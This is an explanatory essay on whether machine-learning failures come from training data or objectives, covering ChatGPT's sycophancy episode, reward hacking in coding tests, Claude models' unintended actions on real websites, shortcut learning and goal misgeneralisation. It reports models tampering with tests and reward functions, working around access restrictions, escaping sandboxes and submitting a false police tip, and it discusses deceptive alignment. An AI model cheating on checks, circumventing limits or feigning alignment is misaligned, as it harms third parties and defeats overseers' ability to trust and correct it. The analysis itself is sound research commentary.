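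Invented numbers show how this could happen without anyone giving a mistaken rating. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the frank answer leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2 - 0.6\,w .$$

The frank answer has the higher total score as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above a third, training favours the flattering answer, even though the separate scores for each answer haven't changed.

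OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the evidence that the signal was responsible is circumstantial. Another possible cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI changed the prompt on 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. But new instructions can suppress behaviour that a model learned in training, so this fix doesn't establish that the old prompt caused the flattery.

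Other research had already linked flattery to human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing data on people's choices between pairs of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. But some of the tendency probably comes from ordinary training text, since Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models tended to repeat users' stated opinions back to them even before any training on ratings.

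Ratings that favour flattery can reflect either bad data or a bad objective. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it. If the user would have taken back the thumbs-up after learning of the plan's flaws, the rating was a mistake, and better-informed raters would have supplied better data. If the user knew about the flaws and simply enjoyed the praise, the rating accurately recorded enjoyment, and the error was treating enjoyment as a proxy for help. The ratings could also be unrepresentative, if people who press the buttons like flattery more than people who don't.

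OpenAI's first statement fits the second possibility best. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). On that account, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded people's reactions correctly, but OpenAI gave too much weight to immediate reactions. I therefore think the objective better explains the sudden change in April, while the data help explain why approval and flattery went together.

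OpenAI's own tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of user feedback that training rewarded. Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model rewarded for thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. Geiger and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with data held back for testing.

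The structural explanation has strong support here too. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could affect the release, and it chose to rely on the positive results from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. If it had done so in April, the flattering model would not have reached the public, whatever had gone wrong in training.

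### Cheating on tasks

Language models also hack their rewards, most visibly in programming. A developer rewards a model when its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests or to write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function.

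*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to count by altering software tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions could not pass, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on one version, which was built from real software bugs. Hiding the tests from models reduced cheating to almost zero.

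Zhong and colleagues built their tasks to expose cheating, while METR's figures come from tests of ability, so neither set of figures measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use. But both show that opportunity strongly affects how often a model cheats. With no change in its training, o3 was more than forty times as likely to cheat on one set of tasks as on the other.

Developers have also looked for the source in training. By May 2025 Anthropic was testing for reward hacking before release, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company had not noticed that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to it until late in that model's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong later. The company trains its models in many environments, each combining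 a task with a way of scoring the result. It concluded that flawed environments, which a model can cheat in or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version without these habits and changed the training environments.

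By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. It let them back into training only once they were fixed. Human reviewers had made some of the problems worse by sometimes dismissing correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms. The 10% is a share of environments, not a rate of cheating, so it can't be compared with METR's figures.

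To test the effect of such environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulated security exercises, this model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and misbehaved in ways that went well beyond the kinds of cheating it had practised. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

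This is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change, but it is harder to tell whether it supports blaming the data or the objective. Anthropic's repair looked much like cleaning a dataset, since staff flagged bad items, removed them and put back corrected ones. But many of these items were bad because their scoring rewarded something other than doing the task. A model that learned to cheat from them had correctly learned what earned reward. I would therefore call the objective the cause for those items, even though engineers found and fixed them with data quality control methods. Impossible tasks are more of a mixture, because they also give the model no honest successes to learn from.

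### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described different incidents, which occurred on real websites. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

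The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", but the website contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never passed to investigators.

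Anthropic named "persistence" as the common feature of most of the incidents, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. That fits a case in which Claude Mythos 5 avoided the fee for a state agency's database by using an access token it had found through the agency's public dashboard. But persistence describes the models' behaviour without explaining how it arose. It also doesn't fit the police tip well, because nothing was blocking Haiku's task.

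Anthropic gave a more ordinary cause for the tip. It had told Claude not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". According to Anthropic, Claude was apparently only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, an explicit ban on submitting forms might have prevented the tip without changing the training data or rewards.

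The August account suggests that persistence may come from rewarding a model in environments that it can pass only by cheating, which teaches it to look for a way round obstacles. But Anthropic proposed this explanation for earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and it said that cheating in training was not the only cause. The tests were also misleading, because the models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

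In September, Anthropic tested how much of the behaviour such confusion could explain. Researchers edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Confusion therefore didn't fully explain that incident, but the result doesn't show whether the training text or the rewards had made the model so willing to continue.

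In response to the October cases, Anthropic was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. It also disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough. The Philadelphia police objected that the company took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay that no change in training would have fixed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, argued that the disclosure showed the need for independent verification.

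### Experiments that separate data from rewards

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing either the data or the rewards and keeping the other fixed. Kalai and colleagues changed the data in theory, proving that a model trained with the usual loss would still make errors even if all its training text were true. The opposite experiment would keep the text and deduct points for wrong answers in post-training. Invented birthdays should then become rarer, because the model has little confidence in any one date. Popular misconceptions should decline less, because a model trained on thousands of repetitions of the same false claim may be confident enough to repeat it despite the penalty.

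To test what causes flattery, OpenAI could keep every thumbs-up rating but retrain the model with less weight on them. It could also keep their original weight and ask better-informed people to rate the same answers again. To test what causes cheating, the cleanest comparison would be between a model trained on Anthropic's 80 flawed environments and one trained on the same tasks with the scoring repaired. Comparing a model before and after training on the flawed environments doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the tasks are also new to the model.

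Withdrawing an update does not show whether the data or the reward caused an error, because it reverses every change at once. Removing a flawed training environment does not show this either, since it removes both the task and its reward. Corrected ratings are the hardest case because, like new labels for Amazon's hiring model, they would be better data but would also change what training rewards.

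## When a model relies on an accidental pattern, is the data at fault?

A model can fail even when its training examples are correct and training rewards the right answers. It may have learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on an accidental pattern in the training data and fails when that pattern is absent. One can blame the data for containing the pattern, or the training process for producing that rule rather than others that fitted the data equally well. People have drawn both lessons from the same, probably untrue, story about tanks.

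### The tank story

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told the best-known version of the tank story in 1992. In it, the US Army trained an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees, and the network succeeded even on photographs held back from training. When the researchers took new pictures in the same woods, it failed completely. They had photographed the empty woods on a cloudy day and the tanks on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

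*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web page that collects decades of retellings, traces none of them to an original report. In some versions the tanks appear on the cloudy day instead. In others the network had to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood, and in one the cause was two rolls of film developed differently. The Dreyfuses called the story a "legend" in the article that *Detecting Tanks* quotes, but Hubert Dreyfus left the word out of a book published the same year.

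The story may have grown from a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles. In a 2013 email, he recalled that the talk, about half a century earlier, was on a network that could detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. No one appears to have confirmed his guess. The talk was probably about a Philco-Ford project that prepared aerial photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. If so, Fredkin was probably wrong. But the Army classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have ended the rumour.

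The story survives because people use it to teach a lesson, though they disagree about which one. Goodacre, Neal and Kell blamed the data. In a 1994 tutorial for chemists, they used the story to illustrate "garbage in—garbage out" and told readers to choose representative training examples. The Dreyfuses blamed what researchers now call inductive bias, arguing that a network won't share people's sense of a reasonable generalisation unless it also shares the brain's architecture and a human upbringing. The legend also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as *Report 422*.

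### Huskies, wolves and snow

Another popular example did happen, but it was set up deliberately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. The researchers had picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

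The researchers wanted to find out whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had led to the prediction, three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is good evidence that shortcuts are hard to spot from a model's answers, but it can't show how often they arise. By 2017 at least one retelling presented the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

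### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In the best-documented medical case, the shortcut arose by accident. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Radiology reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital would help a model predict pneumonia. A model trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

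The researchers scored pneumonia models by the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher risk estimate than a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia scans and 20% of their other scans. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would therefore score about

$$0.91 \times 0.80 + \tfrac12\,(0.91 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86,$$

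where the second term counts pairs from the same hospital as ties. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. Their real model, trained on both hospitals, scored 0.931 on new scans from the two combined. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, where recognising the hospital is no help, and 0.815 in Indiana.

They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how many of the pneumonia patients came from each one. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

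| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This passes the single-change test, and the change was to the data. When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, recognising the hospital no longer helped to predict pneumonia, even though the hospitals were just as easy to recognise as before. The Indiana scores are less certain than the others because only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia.

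Adding X-rays from more hospitals would not remove every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays that show the condition often show a tube too. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube. It might pass tests at hospitals everywhere but miss the condition in untreated patients in an emergency department. The X-rays would represent the hospitals' records well, but not the patients who still need a diagnosis.

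Choosing data for convenience can also create shortcuts. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published COVID-19 models were built with comparison scans of children aged one to five, taken from a well-known online collection. A model could do well on such data just by telling adults from children.

### How a network chooses a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of this kind require both data that allows an unintended solution and a learning method that is more likely to find that solution than the intended one.

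Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: judge the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or look at the position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

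Pictures with stars in every corner would have prevented this, and so would a different network design trained on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. But other designs have other weaknesses. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

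### Same data, different rules

If the data alone determined the rule a model learns, training twice on the same data would produce the same behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a study led by Google researchers. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

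One of their examples is a simulated epidemic in which the data contain no errors at all. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose they grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. Then $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ fits the data, and so does $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

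$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is about 4.5% for the first pair and 30% for the second. No count of early infections can tell them apart, so the pair that the fitting program returns depends on where it starts, as with the boiler gauges. Epidemiologists settle the question with outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks by changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. Fifty image classifiers trained this way averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten models trained the same way to detect eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data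 than on the ordinary test set.

Another of their experiments tested the language model BERT for gender stereotypes. They trained it five times on the same text, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. For each of the 100 resulting models, they measured how closely its association of jobs with women matched US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though all the models had learned from text containing the same stereotypes. The models did about equally well at the task, and the better ones were hardly more stereotyped.

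McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found an even wider range. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some copies used grammar, while others did something close to comparing the words and ignoring their order.

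Some of the variation between seeds is luck that comes from using a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated that, on one language task, the real variation between copies of a smaller BERT was about a quarter of the variation in their test scores. For a larger BERT, almost all of the variation was real. This kind of luck cannot explain a range of 66 points.

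These results are hard to explain by blaming the data. The data were the same for every copy, so they can't be the reason one copy failed and another did not. They explain only why the copies could differ. (If the model is an agent, data that allow such differences can also leave it competently pursuing a goal nobody intended.) The random seed is not a very satisfying explanation either, since no one could have known beforehand which seed to pick.

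D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from ones in which using the accidental pattern improves a model's predictions on the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgement may rely on information that isn't in the photograph. A model that uses the ink will therefore score better on ordinary test data, and identically trained models should all learn to use it. The pneumonia models fit this description better than the BERT copies do.

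One way to tell the two kinds apart is to measure how much worse a model performs when it ignores the pattern. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and found that copies of the model relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. When they removed the time of day from the inputs in a preliminary experiment, the model did just as well on the ordinary test. By contrast, a pneumonia model that ignored which hospital a scan came from would probably score much lower on the two hospitals' combined scans.

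### Patterns that people cannot see

Calling a pattern accidental suggests that it doesn't really predict the label. Adversarial examples complicate this. They are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model get them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these alterations work by changing patterns that do predict the label but are easily disrupted.

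Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number. They call the feature useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a feature for meeting the first condition and takes no account of the second.

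"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that fragile features carry real information. The researchers altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, until an existing model put each one in a different class, and then changed the labels to match. A picture might still look like a dog to any person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the new classes at random. When they had given all the pictures from each class the same wrong label, so that the visible features favoured the wrong answer, it was still right 43.7% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

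So the original data wasn't faulty in the usual sense. The labels were correct, and the fragile clues also worked on new photographs. Yet a model trained in the ordinary way on images changed to keep mainly the robust features was much harder to fool. Changing the loss to penalise errors on the worst altered version of each image also helps. Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because it is people who want a classifier to rely on features they can see.

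They did not claim to explain every adversarial example, and cited some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of parameters. They are more like the differences between models trained with different random seeds, since another model trained on the same data may not share them.

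### Did the data lack the right examples?

Someone who blames the data can reply that all these training sets lacked examples that would have distinguished the accidental rule from the intended one. Pictures of wolves on grass would have exposed the snow rule, and more sentence pairs with the same words in a different order would have exposed the BERT copies that ignored word order. The experiment that equalised the hospitals' pneumonia rates supports this reply.

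The opposing argument is that finite data always fit more than one rule. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{30}$. A trillion training pictures would leave almost all of them unseen. For any rule that fits the trillion, another fits them equally well but gives the opposite answer on some unseen picture. Which rule the model learns must therefore also depend on the learning method's inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point, writing that data "cannot replace making assumptions".

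Both arguments are correct, so neither settles a particular case. After almost any failure on a new input, someone can say that the training set should have included it, much as a critic can always describe a better objective. Blaming the data is more useful when people could have named the missing examples beforehand and collected them with reasonable effort. It is a good explanation for the X-ray failure, because anyone with the records could have compared pneumonia rates by hospital. It is a weaker explanation for the failure on pixelated photographs, because there are endless ways to spoil a picture. A learning method that is less sensitive to such changes would help more there, as would a test that exposes the problem before anyone uses the model.

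*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often skip that test and evaluate X-ray models only on scans from the same source as the training data. This choice doesn't cause the shortcut, but it can allow a model that relies on one to be used on patients.

### Shortcuts in current models

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that biased datasets are a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it. Developers now often vary the brightness of training pictures at random and usually start from a network already trained on a huge, varied collection, so a modern network is unlikely to confuse tanks with the weather. The page also cites a 2011 experiment in which a program's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36% on a different collection of photographs, a serious loss but not a total failure.

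However, larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 public models that connect images with text, spanning 16 families and 24 training datasets, and found that scale alone did not stop models from relying on shortcuts such as backgrounds and nearby objects.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes these correlations to training data in which objects often appear with the same backgrounds, but it proposes removing the association from the trained model rather than the data. *SPELUNKA* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that it is hard to know which patterns to look for. Most earlier methods search for groups of examples on which a model does badly at a specified task, but SPELUNKA looks for unexpected associations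 without needing a task.

Text models take shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models had learned to associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and relied on the association to perform well. GPT-4o and Llama-4 also became less accurate when a familiar structure appeared with a different subject. The researchers called their explanation for those two models speculative, because they could not confirm that the models had been trained on the dataset containing the pattern. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering.

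## How can a system learn the wrong goal from correct feedback?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, whereas an agent, which chooses one action after another, may skilfully carry out a long series of actions that nobody wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the training feedback was correct and the system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. If the system stops acting competently, they call it capability misgeneralisation.

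### From learned optimisation to goal misgeneralisation

The idea grew out of a narrower worry about what would happen if training produced a model that was itself an optimiser, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). An optimiser, as they defined it, searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A program that compares possible chess moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

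They called a trained model that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The programmers choose the objective for training, but nobody writes the objective that the model uses in its search. Training favours any objective that leads to high scores on the training examples, and several may do so.

Their example is an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors then earns the same points as one that aims for red things. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either, and no one can tell which from its training scores.

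Hubinger and colleagues therefore described two separate problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches the designers' intentions. Explanations that blame a wrong objective describe failures of outer alignment. Inner alignment means getting the model's own objective to match the training objective. They compared a failure of inner alignment to human evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, although people may decide not to have children. They did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood.

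*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments and dropped the requirement that the model search internally. It distinguished agents that lose their abilities when conditions change from agents that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong objective, and called the second case an objective robustness failure. The 2022 version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), called it goal misgeneralisation instead, to avoid confusion with a badly specified reward. Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed the new name.

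### What counts as pursuing a goal?

Langosco's team asked whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour better than a rule with no goal behind it. They took a recorded path $\tau$ and calculated how probable it would be if the agent were trying to reach one of a list of possible goals. They then calculated how probable it would be if a "device", a plain rule for turning observations into actions, had produced it. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

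$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues tested this method on paths through a small grid. One path came from an agent that kept going to the square where its goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. That path was about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation than under the device explanation, so they classed it as goal misgeneralisation. Another path came from an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. That path was about 14 times more probable under the device explanation, so they classed it as a capability failure. The method needs a list of possible goals, and they acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

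Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, and they added the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test of capability was whether a little extra training, or a better prompt, would get the system to do the task well.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose someone moves the coin in a game to a ledge the agent cannot reach, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. This meets the definition by Langosco's team, because the agent is pursuing a goal and getting no reward. Shah's team would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have got the coin. Their definition is more useful for assigning blame, since it excludes agents that could not have done what the designers wanted.

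Neither definition requires the system to store a goal. A mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective would usually qualify, but so would an agent that follows habits, provided they make it look as if it is competently pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore said that their experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

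The agent did sometimes pick up the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was bumping into coins by accident.

Small changes to the coin's position in training had a large effect on the agent's behaviour. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often. When Shah's team repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

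Koch and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to run right because "keep moving right" is a simple rule. They saw the same preference for position in a maze game, where they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

They then trained the agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so that position gave no clue. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star, choosing by colour rather than shape. Training had rewarded the two together, so the agent's choice was wrong only if its designers wanted gems.

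A third game shows how a useful step can turn into a goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

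### Shields, a misleading partner and "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes, and it made a similar mistake: it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the worst alternative. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore be a matter of degree.

Researchers had set up those failures deliberately. Shah and colleagues found another failure in an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from demonstrations. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, receiving a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it.

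Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included the rewards and penalties it had just received. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. The agent never earned a reward for following anyone, but its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

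Researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. It did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question first". Nobody had adjusted the model's parameters for this task, so the ambiguity was in the ten short examples.

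### How to recognise a misgeneralised goal

If goal misgeneralisation explains a failure, the system should stay competent when conditions change but no longer achieve the intended result. In the other kind of failure, the system loses competence. When Langosco's team changed the contrast of the images in CoinRun, the agent couldn't play properly, and nobody would have described it as pursuing a different goal.

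A misgeneralised goal also differs from a badly chosen objective in the reward the agent gets for misbehaving. The boat in CoastRunners scored well by circling for points, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly when it misbehaves, because its reward still counts only coins.

On this account, we should also expect ordinary tests to miss the fault, as they miss shortcuts. If a developer tests the agent on CoinRun levels held back from training, the agent passes because the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. To expose the wrong goal, a test has to include situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour.

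Greater capability can make the harm worse. An agent that wanders at random among the coloured spheres scores near zero, while one that skilfully follows a misleading partner scores far below zero. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Its improving skill then created a new situation, in which it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

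In an extreme case, a system knows that its designers will shut it down if it behaves badly. It could pursue a goal of its own by behaving well until it was safe to stop. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment, and Shah and colleagues describe it as a case in which the intended system and the deceptive one behave identically throughout training. Their argument shows that training scores can't rule out the deceptive system, but not how likely training is to produce one.

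The evidence also does not show that more capable models misgeneralise more often. Koch and colleagues suggested that a larger model may misgeneralise less when the true goal is hard to recognise, because it can recognise that goal instead of relying on a substitute. The earlier prediction concerns how much damage a wrong goal does once a system has it.

### Would more varied training fix it?

These failures can also be explained by a lack of variety in the training data. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels nearly solved the problem, and the shield collector behaved well when trained on longer episodes. Because each test changed only one thing, the results are strong evidence for this explanation.

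But the shield collector's short episodes already contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. It had little reason to act on the difference, and longer episodes helped because pursuing the wrong goal then lost it more reward.

A few helpful examples may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and varied how often it was elsewhere. The mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%, while a maze with cheese on a dish needed only about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

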